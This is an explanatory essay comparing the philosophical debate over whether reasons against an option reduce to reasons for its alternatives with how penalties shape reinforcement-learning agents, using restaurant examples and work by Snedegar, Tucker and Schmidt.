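# Do penalties on actions reduce to rewards for the alternatives? Reasons against, side-effect penalties and learned agents

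## What would it mean for a penalty to be a reward for something else?

A reason for an option counts in favour of choosing it, and a reason against an option counts against choosing it. Some philosophers hold that the difference is only one of wording, and that a reason against an option is nothing more than a reason for one or more of its alternatives. A similar idea arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer can discourage an action by attaching a penalty to it. The agent compares its actions with each other, so a penalty on one makes the rest relatively more attractive. *The reduction* is the claim that a reason against an option (or a penalty on an action) is nothing more than a reason (or reward) for one or more alternatives. This claim is close to a truism when there are two options,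 but not when there are three.

Suppose a diner has to pick one of three restaurants for lunch. A is crowded, B is very crowded, C is empty, and the diner dislikes waiting for a table. A's crowding is a reason against A. Is it also a reason for B, for C, for both, or for neither?

C comes to mind first, because it has no wait, and B alone is hard to take seriously. But one could object that C's emptiness is the whole reason to go there and that A's crowding has no bearing on it, so the answer is "neither". One could also argue for "both", since anything that makes A worse improves the relative position of all its competitors. But most listeners would be puzzled by a diner who went to B, where the wait is longer, and gave A's crowding as a reason.

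### Reasons on a scale

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses "option" for anything that one can evaluate as permissible, required and so on. Options are alternatives to each other when selecting one means rejecting the others. In the entry's example, Sarah promised to visit her mother, but she would find it more restful to stay at home. Both facts are reasons, though they support incompatible actions, and if the promise matters more, it *outweighs* the rest she would get. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that they count to some extent without settling the matter alone, and a reason's weight is how much it counts. Some facts matter only indirectly, by determining whether another fact has any weight. If someone forced Sarah to make the promise, it may be no reason to do anything. Similarly, in the lunch example, A's crowding would not count against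 A for a diner who liked a packed room.

Weighing reasons is usually pictured as a balance with a pan for each option. Each reason for an option is a marble in its pan, with heavier marbles for weightier reasons, and the lowest pan wins. A's good cooking goes into A's pan, but its crowding can't go there as an ordinary marble, because that would push A towards winning. One could tie a balloon to the pan instead, but then one has to explain how balloons and marbles combine. The reduction uses only marbles, which is much of its appeal. It leaves A's pan alone and adds marbles to the others, so that A rises relative to them. But then one has to decide which of the other pans should get a marble, a question that the balloon did not raise. This report calls it the *Which Alternatives* question.

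More exact statements have the same gap. On a standard principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, an option is permissible if and only if the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any single alternative. The principle compares options two at a time and includes only reasons for them, not reasons against them.

The entry reports the philosopher Chris Tucker's view that nothing is missing within a single contest between two options. "Joe is taller than Jack" and "Jack is shorter than Joe" describe the same relation, and speakers choose between them according to what they want to stress. Tucker thinks reasons for and against work the same way. When the diner compares A with C, the wish to avoid a wait can be called either a reason for C or a reason against A. When the diner compares A with B, the same wish is a reason for A, since the queue at B is longer.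 This account covers only pairs, but the diner wanted to know how A's crowding bears on a choice among three options.

The entry also gives an example of three shops, taken from Justin Snedegar's work on how English speakers use the word "reason". The mid-priced shop's prices count against it and in favour of the cheapest shop, but not in favour of the most expensive one. Snedegar concludes that a reason favours an option *rather than* certain specified others, which can vary. If people talk this way, A's crowding is a reason for C but not for B.

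### The restaurants as three actions

In reinforcement learning the agent is the part of the system that chooses. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes the return from time t as

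G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by hurrying. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

A penalty is a negative term in the reward. Because the return adds up all the rewards that follow, a penalty on one action also lowers the return of the earlier steps that lead to it. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent must take two steps down the street before it can enter A, a penalty of 4 for entering A lowers the return of setting out toward A by 0.81 × 4 = 3.24.

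The lunch example needs little of this, because there is one state and one choice, and nothing the agent does affects what it can do later. Researchers call this a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. Suppose the food is worth 12 at A, 11 at B and 10 at C. An agent that has learned these values goes to A. The designer prefers that it not queue, and subtracts 4 from A's reward for crowding. The table compares this penalty with some other options the designer had.

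| Reward scheme | A (crowded) | B (very crowded) | C (empty) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 12 | 11 | 10 | A |
| Penalty of 4 on A | 8 | 11 | 10 | B |
| Reward of 4 for B and for C | 12 | 15 | 14 | B |
| Reward of 4 for C only | 12 | 11 | 14 | C |
| Penalty of 4 on A and 8 on B | 8 | 3 | 10 | C |

The penalty on A moves B from 1 behind A to 3 ahead, and C from 2 behind to 2 ahead. Both gain 4 relative to A, and the gap between them stays the same. So the agent goes to B, which was already slightly ahead of C on food, and waits longer than it would have at A. B is the *substitute*, the action an agent takes in place of the one the designer penalised.

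For bare numbers, then, "both" is the right answer to the lunch question, even though it sounded odd coming from a diner. The diner objects to A because of the wait, and that objection applies even more strongly to B, but the number −4 doesn't include the reason for the penalty. A designer who knows about B can restore that reason by penalizing crowding wherever it occurs, as in the last row, and then the agent goes to C.

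### Identity, verdict and learning

"Reduce" can stand for three different claims, and a person may accept one of them while rejecting another.

The strictest claim is *identity*, which says that A's crowding simply is a reason for some alternative, and that there is no further fact of its counting against A. This is stronger than the claim that every reason against A comes with a reason for something else, since two distinct facts might always occur together. Picking the right winner doesn't establish identity either. Someone could drop marbles into the pans of B and C, pick the correct restaurant every time, and still deny that A's crowding is a reason for B. Identity is a claim about what reasons are, and most of the philosophical argument concerns it. For reward functions it is hardly in dispute, because a reward function assigns numbers to actions, and the assignments in the table's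 second and third rows are different.

A second claim, *same verdict*, is that the two descriptions make the same options best. The second and third rows pass this test. Every number in the third row is 4 higher than the one above it, so the gaps are the same and B is best in both. A reward for C alone fails because it makes C best. A reward for B alone gives 12, 15 and 10, so B wins, just as it does under the penalty. But if B closes for the afternoon, the agent picks C under the penalty, by 10 to 8, and A under the reward for B, by 12 to 10. Two schemes can therefore make the same action best in one set of options and different actions best in a smaller set, and an agent in use will face many sets. In tasks with many steps there is a further condition, mainly whether the agent's own actions can change how many rewards it collects.

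The third claim, *same learning*, is that training with either description gives the same behaviour. This can be false even when the two descriptions agree about what is best, because an agent in training does not have the table. It tries an action and receives a number for that action. A penalty on A therefore has an effect only when the agent goes to A, and a reward on C only when it goes to C. If the agent starts out going to A nine times in ten and to C hardly ever, the penalty has an effect at once, while the reward on C may change nothing for a long time.

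Critchfield, Paletz and colleagues (2003), in *Punishment in human choice*, compared two psychological models of how punishment and reward combine when people choose. In the direct-suppression model (de Villiers, 1980), punishing a response subtracts from the rewards for that response. In the competitive-suppression model (Deluty, 1976), punishing a response adds to the rewards for the other one. Deluty's model states the reduction as a law of behaviour, and its predictions differ from those of direct suppression. Both models start from the matching law, on which people divide their responses between two options in proportion to the rewards each yields. Suppose one button yields 40 rewards an hour and another yields 20, but the first also delivers 10 punishments an hour, each as strong as a reward. Direct suppression subtracts 10 from the first button's rewards, leaving 30 against 20, so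 it predicts that 60% of presses go to the first button. Competitive suppression adds 10 to the second button's rewards, giving 40 against 30, so it predicts about 57%.

A gap of three points is small, but researchers can measure which model fits better. A later paper, *Toward a contemporary quantitative model of punishment*, reports that earlier work, including that of Critchfield and colleagues, had favoured subtraction, though it calls the testing behind that conclusion incomplete. So the evidence leans against the reduction as an account of how living creatures learn, but does not settle the question. Comparing these models also cannot answer the Which Alternatives question, because with two responses there is only one alternative.

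With three actions, an agent that eventually learns to choose the best one may first choose a bad one more often. *Gradient Coupling* (2025), a study of how agents learn across many steps, analyses a case with one good action and two flawed ones. The probability of the milder flaw may rise during training because the much more serious flaw draws a much heavier penalty. In the long run, according to the paper's analysis, the good action takes probability from both. In the lunch example, a heavy penalty on B may send the agent to A more often for a while, even though A carries a penalty too. Two reward schemes that agree on the best restaurant can therefore differ in how much time the agent spends at the bad ones during training, and in the agent that results if the designer stops training early.

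### Why a designer cares

The second row of the table is harmless because nobody suffers much from a long wait. If A were a destructive computer command and B a more destructive one, a designer who penalised only A would make things worse, even though the penalty worked.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, treats this as a general matter of reward design. Its example is a model that can run searches while answering a question. Extra searches occasionally help the model's other rewards and rarely hurt them, so the number of searches drifts upwards unless wasted ones are penalised. The designers added a penalty on excess searches to stop this drift, not to make the model tidy. The collection advises asking what behaviour the absence of each part of a reward would permit, because training tends to find whatever is left unpenalised. A penalty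 on A discourages A but leaves B unpenalised.

An agent can nearly always avoid a penalty by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties for specific actions that a program can check, reports that when the penalty was used without a reward for finishing the task, the agent settled into inaction and success fell to zero on every random seed. Similarly, an agent that is penalized for crowds and gets no reward for eating has no incentive to leave the house. The paper recommends keeping the task reward and pairing the penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent has a specific action to move towards as well as one to avoid. The penalty alone makes inaction and the compliant action equally more attractive relative to the bad action, so a larger penalty would not do what the credit does, which is to favor the alternative the designer wants.

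It is harder to single out one alternative as the one being rewarded when there are many. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model as a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it could produce next. A vocabulary commonly has tens of thousands of tokens. Penalizing one token raises the relative standing of all the others, whatever sentences they would begin, and no designer has inspected more than a few of those sentences.

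## Which alternatives could a reason against an option support?

Snedegar (2017), in *Reasons for and reasons against*, raised the challenge and rejected all the natural answers to it. Tucker (2021), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, named it the Which Alternatives question. Snedegar argues against identity, the strictest form of the reduction, but does not dispute the weaker claim that many reasons against one option are also reasons for another.

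### What the reduction would save

The main argument for the reduction is that it makes a theory of reasons simpler. If reasons against are a separate kind of thing, the theory needs two relations, "reason for" and "reason against", and two kinds of competition. When someone chooses between a complex wine and a refreshing beer, a reason for one drink competes with a reason for the other. When someone decides whether to eat a tasty but unhealthy burger, a reason for eating it competes with a reason against eating it. The theory then has to combine the results of both kinds of competition into one conclusion about what to do. With the reduction, there is one relation, and the only competition is between reasons for rival options.

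The reduction also easily explains opportunity cost, the good that a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. A lawyer's high salary is a reason to become a lawyer. It also seems to be a reason against becoming a philosopher, because philosophers miss out on it. If reasons against an option are just reasons for its alternatives, these are the same reason, and the salary counts only once, in favor of becoming a lawyer.

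An example in *Competing Reasons* (Snedegar 2019) shows what the reduction can help explain. Pressing either of two buttons will get you the same $100 bill, but button 2 also gives you a painful electric shock, so you should obviously press button 1. Suppose a theory requires whichever option has the weightiest reasons in its favour. The $100 is an equally strong reason for pressing either button, so it can't explain why button 1 is required. The theory gives the right answer if the shock counts as a reason for pressing button 1.

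One could instead weigh the reasons for each button against the reasons against that same button, as the philosopher Mark Schroeder does. But if the shock is milder, so that you would happily put up with it for $100, the reasons for pressing button 2 outweigh the reasons against it, and you seem to be required to press it. Schroeder can avoid this result if the $100 from button 1 is a reason for not pressing button 2, and hence a reason against pressing it. So both ways of comparing reasons need some link between the reasons against one option and the reasons for others. Snedegar thinks most philosophers who rely on this link haven't stated it.

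### A reason for some alternative

If a reason against A is just a reason for some alternative, then the reasons against A are all the reasons for B, all the reasons for C, and so on. The balance makes this look right, because a marble in any other pan makes A's pan rise. This view also fits opportunity costs.

Treating a reason against one option as a reason for a single alternative doesn't suit queues. Add a fourth restaurant, D, which is as empty as C, and suppose that A's crowding is a reason for C alone. It then favours C over A, B and D by the same amount, so it counts against D exactly as much as against A, although D has no queue. Snedegar objects that a typical reason against an option *targets* that option, picking out something bad about it in particular. The long hours of a legal career target law, and the high prices at a coffee shop target that shop, but a reason for C need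 not pick out anything about A.

He rightly limits this claim to typical reasons against an option. The lawyer's salary isn't a reason against philosophy in particular, since it counts just as much against becoming a baker. So "a reason for some alternative" describes opportunity costs quite well. But it fails for the reasons most people would think of first, which come from a defect in the option itself, such as a queue.

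*Competing Reasons* also objects that the reduction gets the order of explanation wrong. Someone is choosing among a blue shirt, a red shirt and a green shirt, and the blue one is boring. If that is a reason to wear the red one, Snedegar argues, it is so because it is a reason against the blue one, and not the other way round. This objection is less persuasive than the point about targeting, because a person who accepts the reduction thinks there is one fact here with two descriptions, and so will deny that either explains the other. Still, that reply is easier to believe with two shirts than with three, since someone who calls the blue shirt boring need not have any other shirt in mind.

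### "Not A" and "B or C"

Few philosophers have offered an account of reasons against. Most of those who have, including Schroeder and Thomas Nagel, take a reason against an action to be a reason for not doing it. On this account, the crowding at restaurant A counts against A specifically, because it is a reason for not going to A, and going to any other restaurant is compatible with not going to A.

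But the diner is choosing among A, B and C, and not going to A isn't one of those options. If A's crowding counts against A only by supporting an alternative, that alternative must be one the diner can pick, and so far the crowding supports only not going to A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why adding "not A" to the list of options is awkward. Your reasons to drink something often don't compete with your reasons to drink water, because you can do both at once. Similarly, a diner who goes to C is also not going to A, so a reason for not going to A doesn't compete with a reason for going to C, and "not A" can't be weighed against C as a separate option.

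Another answer is that A's crowding is a reason for the disjunction of the alternatives, "B or C". This also singles out A, the only restaurant that the disjunction omits. But the diner can only go to "B or C" by going to B or going to C, so the disjunction isn't a separate option either. If the options cover everything the diner could do, including skipping lunch, "not A" is equivalent to the disjunction of all the other options.

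None of this is a problem if the diner is only deciding whether to go to A. Then "not A" is itself an option and the only alternative, so it is also "some alternative", "every alternative" and the disjunction of the alternatives. All the answers pick out the same option, which is why the reduction is easy to believe when one thinks about choices with two options.

Snedegar raises a second problem for the disjunction in a note. B is even more crowded than A, yet a diner who goes to B has done "B or C" and so would count as complying with the reason against A. This is odd, because the reason against A is its queue, and B's queue is longer.

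### A reason for every alternative

A reason against one option could also be treated as a separate reason for each of the others. If restaurant A is crowded, that is one reason for B and another for C. The crowding still counts against A in particular, because A is the only restaurant that gets no support, and this view doesn't require any extra options.

It also makes A's crowding a reason for going to B, where the wait is longer. Snedegar rejects this, and his explanation relies on a common view that reasons depend on *objectives*, which are desires on some theories and values such as honesty or friendship on others. On this view, there is a reason for an option that does well by an objective and a reason against one that does badly. The objective here is to avoid a long wait. A's crowding counts against A because it makes A do badly by that objective, but B does worse, so it is hard to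 see how the same objective could make A's crowding a reason for B. A's crowding is still a reason against A even though B is crowded too, at least while C is available with no crowd.

The parallel case in *Competing Reasons* has a green shirt that is even more boring than the blue one. Snedegar argues that the blue shirt's dullness is a reason against choosing it but no reason at all for choosing the green one. He draws a stronger conclusion here, that even someone who gives up the identity claim would be wrong to hold that every reason against an option is *also* a reason for each of the alternatives.

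### How a reason for "not A" could reach the menu

People who favour "not A" or "B or C" have a natural answer to the complaint about the menu. Reasons often pass from one action to a related one, and a rule for when they do so is a *transmission principle*. If A's crowding is a reason for not going to A, perhaps it passes from there to the particular restaurants. Snedegar tests this idea with what he calls the *Facilitative Principle*:

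If r is a non-derivative reason for doing X, and doing Y facilitates doing X, then r is a reason for doing Y.

A non-derivative reason for X is one that doesn't depend on a reason for something else. "Facilitates" covers both means of doing something and ways of doing it. Starting the car facilitates going to the shop because it is a means of getting there, and driving to the shop facilitates it because it is one way of going.

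Joseph Raz had defended a similar idea in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, where he argued that, with some qualifications, people have reasons to facilitate the realization of anything of value. In *Instrumental Rationality*, a reply to critics, he stressed that this facilitative principle covers only derivative reasons, which people have because they have reasons to do something else.

The principle works well in ordinary cases. Suppose your friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a cake, and you have to choose between baking a chocolate cake and baking chocolate cookies. Baking a chocolate cake is a way of baking a cake and baking cookies isn't, so her birthday is a reason to bake the chocolate cake. The principle turns a reason for something unspecific into a reason for a particular option, which is what we need to do with a reason for "not A".

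But it does too much:

1. A's crowding is a non-derivative reason for not going to A.
2. Going to B is a way of not going to A.
3. So A's crowding is a reason for going to B.

The same steps work for C, and they also work if we start from "going to B or C", since going to B is a way of doing that too. So with the Facilitative Principle added, both "not A" and "B or C" put a marble in every pan except A's. These marbles are derivative, but the more crowded restaurant still gets one, which was the objection to supporting every alternative.

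The principle seems to allow too many reasons even in cases that don't involve reasons against. Suppose your friend has a severe walnut allergy. Her birthday is a reason to bake her a cake, and baking a walnut cake is a way of baking a cake, so the principle implies that her birthday is a reason to bake her a walnut cake. Some would say that it is a slight reason, far outweighed by the allergy. Others would say that it is no reason at all and that we need a stricter principle. If they are right, the problem in the three steps may be the principle rather than the reduction.

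Snedegar expects that the principle needs refining, and he says he has no general argument that a refined version couldn't help. But he insists that any replacement must be plausible for reasons in general, not just for restaurants with queues, and must keep the good cases, like the chocolate cake.

That condition may not be hard to meet. Suppose a reason for doing something passes only to the ways of doing it that serve the objective behind the reason. The objective behind the cake is to please your friend, so the birthday supports the chocolate cake and not the walnut one. The objective behind avoiding A is to avoid a wait, so A's crowding supports C and not B. This sketch would need testing on many more cases, but it treats cakes and restaurants alike and blocks the step to B. So the collapse into "every alternative" is a serious problem for the simple principle, but it is much less clear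 that every principle has this problem.

### Three criteria, and a conflict between them

Snedegar takes three criteria for a successful account from these failures:

- A typical reason against an option targets it, which means that it bears on that option differently from the way it bears on the alternatives.
- A reason against an option bears on choices among several specific options, and not only on the choice whether to take that one.
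- A reason against an option is not a reason for alternatives that do even worse by the objective behind it.

He uses them to sort the answers one at a time, but together they are a bigger problem for the reduction than that suggests. Suppose that counting against A consists entirely in supporting other options on the menu. For A to be the only restaurant without support, B has to get some, even though B is more crowded than A. If B gets none, then A and B are in the same position, and A's crowding counts against B exactly as much as against A. Whenever some alternative is worse than A in the same respect, no choice of which alternatives to support can meet both the demand for a target and the ban on supporting worse alternatives.

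This helps assess a proposal that Snedegar dismisses rather quickly, that a reason against A is a reason for the disjunction of only *some* of the alternatives, leaving out any that are even worse than A in the relevant respect. He objects that this will not be very systematic, which seems unfair, because "leave out whatever does worse" is a general rule. A better objection is that the proposal fails to single out A. If B is left out, the reason supports only C, and a reason for C counts against A and B equally.

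The stricter transmission principle does slightly better, because the underlying reason is still a reason for *not going to A*, which singles out A. But on the menu that reason works only by supporting C, so it again counts against A and B equally. A defender would have to say that the reason need only single out A before it is applied to the menu. That position is available, but it concedes that singling out A makes no difference to the comparison the diner has to make.

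All this depends on the assumption that a reason either supports an option or doesn't, regardless of what the option is compared with. Tucker, who defends the reduction, drops this assumption and asks what a reason supports in each pair of options separately.

### Does it matter if the ranking is right?

Someone defending the view that a reason against one option supports every alternative can point out that B's crowding is a reason too. B is more crowded than A, so the reason against B is stronger, and it supports A more than A's crowding supports B. For example, leaving the food aside, A's crowding might have a weight of 4 and B's a weight of 8.

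| Source of support | A (crowded) | B (very crowded) | C (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's crowding | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B's crowding | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

C comes first, A second and B last, which is the right order. Subtracting each restaurant's crowding from its own score would give −4 for A, −8 for B and 0 for C, with the same order and gaps. B seems not to deserve its marble, but A's is twice as heavy, so nobody who weighs reasons this way will choose B to escape the crowd at A.

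The calculation adds the weights of reasons, but Snedegar is careful not to assume that they simply add up. Suppose, as an extreme case, that when two reasons of the same kind support an option, only the heavier counts. Then C's total falls from 12 to 8 and it ties with A, although A has a queue and C has none. Counting the crowds directly against A and B would still put C first, because neither A nor B has more than one reason of that kind against it. So the reply works if weights add, but otherwise it needs a further argument.

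Snedegar accepts that treating a reason against an option as a reason for every alternative might be adequate if a theory of reasons only had to rank options correctly. But he thinks such a theory should also explain the claims people are willing to make about reasons, such as that A's crowding can't be a reason to go somewhere even more crowded. He adds that a reason for an option tends to make it more rational to choose, and A's crowding doesn't do this for B. He admits that these points may not be decisive, since most philosophical theories have to reject some ordinary claims, but he thinks they count seriously against the view.

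This answer has no force against someone who, like the designer in the lunch example, cares only about which restaurant comes out best. That person can accept everything Snedegar says about ordinary talk. But the ranking reply defends only the same-verdict claim, and Snedegar's target was the identity claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that the best account of reasons for and against may depend on whether the aim is to explain how people use the word "reason" or how reasons determine what is permissible.

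The point about ordinary rationality is also weaker than it looks. If the crowd at A doubles, B becomes a better choice compared with A, but its standing compared with C stays the same. Whether the crowd at A makes B "more rational to choose" depends on which comparison is meant, and someone who accepts the reduction may say that the phrase has no meaning beyond such comparisons.

Tucker doubts that we can learn much about reasons from the oddness of such claims. Discussing a similar case, he suggests that when everyone can see that one reason cancels another, there is no point in mentioning either. On this view, A's crowding could be a reason for B that nobody bothers to mention because B's longer queue so obviously outweighs it. This may partly explain the oddness. But if you asked the diner to list everything that can be said for B, however slight, the diner might well include "A has a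 queue too". That sounds more like a reply to someone who has just complained about B's queue than a point in B's favour.

If fifty crowded restaurants opened in the same town, the diner would have fifty more reasons to eat at C, though nothing about C had changed. The ranking would still be correct, which is enough for someone who wants only the ranking. But the list of reasons would seem very strange to anyone who wants to know what counts in favor of eating at C.

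## Can the reduction be saved?

The diner ends up with fifty extra reasons to eat at C only if the diner weighs all fifty together. If the diner compares C with one restaurant at a time, each comparison includes only one rival queue, and so only one such reason for C. Tucker defends the reduction by treating all weighing as a comparison between two options. Thomas Schmidt, another philosopher who accepts the reduction, instead adds rules about how reasons pass from one option to another.

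### Two kinds of weight

Tucker, following the philosopher Joshua Gert, first distinguishes two kinds of weight a reason can have. A reason has *justifying weight* for an option if it makes that option permissible, and *requiring weight* if it makes the *alternative* impermissible, in both cases unless there are weighty enough reasons on the other side. The fact that a cookie will make you happy has justifying weight for eating it. If you can avoid killing a child in the road only by stopping your car, you have a reason with requiring weight for stopping, because it makes driving on impermissible.

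Many reasons have both kinds of weight, but perhaps not in equal amounts. In Tucker's example, a soldier named Liv can jump on a grenade, which will kill her but save five others, or stay safe and let them die. Most people think she may jump, and that it would be admirable, but she doesn't have to. On a standard explanation, the five lives have both kinds of weight, say 500 of each, while Liv's own life has a justifying weight of 1,000 and no requiring weight, because morality is mainly about other people. If each reason had a single weight, the comparison would be 500 for jumping against 1,000 for staying safe, and jumping would be wrong.

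Tucker's model therefore uses two scales. When there are two options, the rules are:

- An option is permissible if and only if the justifying weight for it is at least as great as the requiring weight for the alternative.
- The alternative is impermissible if and only if the requiring weight for the option is greater than the justifying weight for the alternative.

An option is required when it is permissible and its alternative is not. Jumping is permissible because 500 is more than 0. Staying safe is also permissible, because its justifying weight of 1,000 is more than jumping's requiring weight of 500.

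In *The Weight of Reasons*, a later book manuscript, Tucker gives a less heroic example. You could spend some money on a nice dinner out or do more good by giving it to an effective charity, and either seems permissible. The enjoyment does more to make the dinner permissible than to make it required. Tucker concedes that a theory on which people must always do the best they can doesn't need two weights. The agent in the lunch example follows a rule like this, since it has one number for each restaurant and goes to the one with the highest. So the two weights matter less for penalties than what Tucker says about pairs of options.

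### "Against this" and "for that"

If there are two kinds of weight, "reason against" has two meanings as well. Suppose you can take a new job in another town or stay where you are. The new town is less pleasant, and moving would mean breaking a promise to look after your sister's children once a week. The unpleasant town helps to make staying permissible, so it has justifying weight against taking the job. The promise helps to make taking the job impermissible, so it has requiring weight against taking it. (The promise also helps to make staying permissible, so it has both kinds.)

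| Weight against taking the job | The same weight, described as weight for staying | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying weight against taking it | Justifying weight for staying | Pushes staying towards being permissible |
| Requiring weight against taking it | Requiring weight for staying | Pushes taking the job towards being impermissible |

The two descriptions in each row are equivalent by definition. Justifying weight against taking the job and justifying weight for staying are both whatever pushes staying towards being permissible. Tucker concludes that the reduction is a conceptual truth about pairs, like the equivalence of "taller" and "shorter", so no example could refute it.

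He considers an apparent counterexample to the reduction. Two children are in a burning building, and you can carry both as easily as one. You will get the same severe burns whether you save one or both. The burns seem to be a reason against saving both children, but they hardly seem to be a reason for saving only one.

Tucker's reply depends on what reasons are. On the view he calls *comparativism*, a reason is always a difference between options. The burns are the same in both rescues, so they aren't a reason for or against either in this comparison. On the opposite view, *noncomparativism*, a reason can be a fact about one option alone. The burns from saving both are then a reason for saving one, and the burns from saving one are a reason for saving both, so they cancel out. On either view, any reason against one option is also a reason for the other.

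This is a good reply, but it relies on defining reasons by how they affect permissibility, and Tucker says he will defend that approach only by showing how useful it is. Others may think that a reason for an option must be something that a person could sensibly choose the option for. They can accept both rows of the table and still deny that the burns are a reason to leave a child behind.

He has another argument for people like Snedegar, who accept that reasons have weight but don't want to put them on scales. To push an option towards being permissible is to push it away from being impermissible. We can picture this as a balance with the same option, taking the job, on both sides. The left pan holds whatever makes it permissible, and the right pan holds whatever makes it impermissible. But whatever makes taking the job impermissible is requiring weight for staying, so we can relabel the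 right pan "staying" without moving anything, which gives us an ordinary scale with a different option on each side.

The relabelling step uses the second row of the table, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects the table. It also works only when there is one alternative. If A's crowding tends to make going to A impermissible, we could relabel the right pan "not going to A", but we would still have to ask which restaurant that is.

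### The child, the promise and the bystander

When there are three or more options, Tucker compares them in pairs. An option is permissible if and only if, in every pair, its justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's requiring weight. In the book he says that the most accurate model has a scale for each alternative, though he mostly uses two because using many is tedious.

The weights can change from one pair to the next. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*, having vegetarian guests gives you a reason to choose vegetable lasagna over roast duck, but not over mushroom risotto. Something similar happens in the Café or Kid puzzle, which Frances Kamm and Daniel Muñoz discussed before Tucker.

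A child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and get severe burns, stand around, or keep a promise to meet a friend at a café. If the café weren't an option, it would be permissible to stand around, because nobody has to accept such severe burns. But with the café available, it seems wrong to stand around, since you could at least keep your promise. This is strange, because the promise matters much less than the child. Two broken fingers would excuse missing the café but not letting a child die. If avoiding the burns is enough to justify not saving the child, why isn't it enough to justify not going to the café?

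Tucker answers that you avoid the burns at the café too. He gives the child's life a requiring weight of 100, the promise a requiring weight of 25, and avoiding the burns a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. The table adds the assumption that the child's life and the promise each have as much justifying weight as requiring weight.

| Option | Compared with | Justifying weight for the option | Requiring weight for the alternative | Does the option survive? |
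|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand around | Save the child | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Stand around | Café | 0 | 25 | No |
| Café | Save the child | At least 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Café | Stand around | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Save the child | Stand around | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Save the child | Café | 100 | 25 | Yes |

Standing around loses only to the café, and in that comparison the burns don't count. A single total of 500 for standing around would have beaten both 100 and 25. So the fact that saving the child would burn you is a reason for standing around in one comparison but not in another.

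### Tucker's answers to the Which Alternatives question

His general answer is that, when we compare an option with a particular alternative, a consideration is a reason for the alternative if and only if it is a reason against the option. He admits that this answer, though completely general, is not very informative. To say more, we have to decide whether reasons are differences between options.

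If they are, a reason against A supports exactly the alternatives that are better than A in that respect. The shorter wait at C is a reason for C and against A. When the diner compares A with B, where the wait is longer, the difference is a reason for A.

If reasons can be facts about one option, they can be what Tucker calls *local* or *remote*. A local reason for or against an option comes from that option or its consequences, while a remote one comes from an alternative. The queue at restaurant A is a local reason against A, so it supports the other restaurant in every comparison that includes A. A lawyer's salary is a local reason for law and a remote reason against philosophy. It counts against philosophy when you compare philosophy with law, but not with baking. So a local reason against an option supports every alternative, while a remote reason against it supports only the alternatives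 it comes from.

Here are both answers for the lunch example, with weights of 4 for A's crowding and 8 for B's, leaving out the food.

| Comparison | If reasons are differences | If reasons are facts about one option |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4 for C | A's queue: 4 for C |
| A and B | 4 for A | A's queue: 4 for B; B's queue: 8 for A |
| B and C | 8 for C | B's queue: 8 for C |

The last column gives the same winners if we can subtract one weight from another, but it makes A's crowding a reason for B. Snedegar made the same objection to supporting every alternative. In the column for differences, B gets no support from A's crowding. That column also distinguishes A from B, because A loses to C and beats B, while B loses to both. This resolves the conflict between Snedegar's criteria, which seemed to require A's crowding to support B in order to single out A. The conflict arose only because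 we wanted one list of supported options for the whole menu.

Still, a difference between A and C is as much about C as about A. It takes a pattern across several comparisons to single out A. Snedegar may want something more direct, since people can object to A's queue before thinking about where else to go.

The designer's penalty of 4 on A alone behaves like a local reason. Adding the penalty of 8 on B produces the same gaps as the column of differences.

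The distinction between local and remote reasons also brings back some of what the reduction was supposed to remove. If C has good coffee, then the coffee and A's queue both favor C over A. But if C closes, the coffee stops mattering, while A's queue still counts against A when we compare A with B. So we have to say which option each reason comes from, as well as that it is a reason for C. And a reason that comes from A and favors every rival of A sounds a lot like an ordinary reason against A. Tucker can correctly reply that there is still only one relation in each comparison. But knowing which restaurant a reason favors in one comparison isn't enough to tell us what happens when the options change.

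### Schmidt's two principles

Schmidt holds that what people ought to do depends only on the balance of their reasons, and that a reason against an option is just a reason for not choosing it. Arridge's *How Should We Understand the Balancing View of Ought?* explains and then criticizes the argument Schmidt gave in a 2024 article.

On one simple rule, an option is impermissible if and only if the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it. In *Anne's Choice*, Anne can stay at home, go for a walk or go for a bike ride. She has promised to stay at home and has no other non-derivative reasons. She clearly ought to stay at home. But there are no reasons against the walk or the ride, so the rule implies that both are permissible.

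Schmidt therefore adds the principle that a non-derivative reason *for* an option provides reasons *against* each alternative. Anne's promise is then a reason against both the walk and the ride, and the rule gives the right answer.

The new principle gives the wrong result in *Dining Decision*. Belinda can order soup, salad or salami. The soup is delicious, which is a reason to order it, and cold, which is an equally weighty reason not to. There are no other non-derivative reasons, so she could reasonably order any of the three. But if the two reasons have a weight of 3 each, the new principle turns the soup's deliciousness into a reason of weight 3 against the salad and another against the salami. Nothing counts in favour of either, so both are impermissible, even though Belinda has no more reason to order the soup than to refuse it.

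To fix this, Schmidt adds a principle in the other direction: a non-derivative reason *against* an option provides reasons *for* each *optimal* alternative. An alternative is optimal if non-derivative reasons don't support any other alternative more strongly. The salad and the salami are equally good, so both are optimal alternatives to the soup. The soup's coldness gives each of them a reason of weight 3, which balances the reason against the soup, so all three orders are permissible again.

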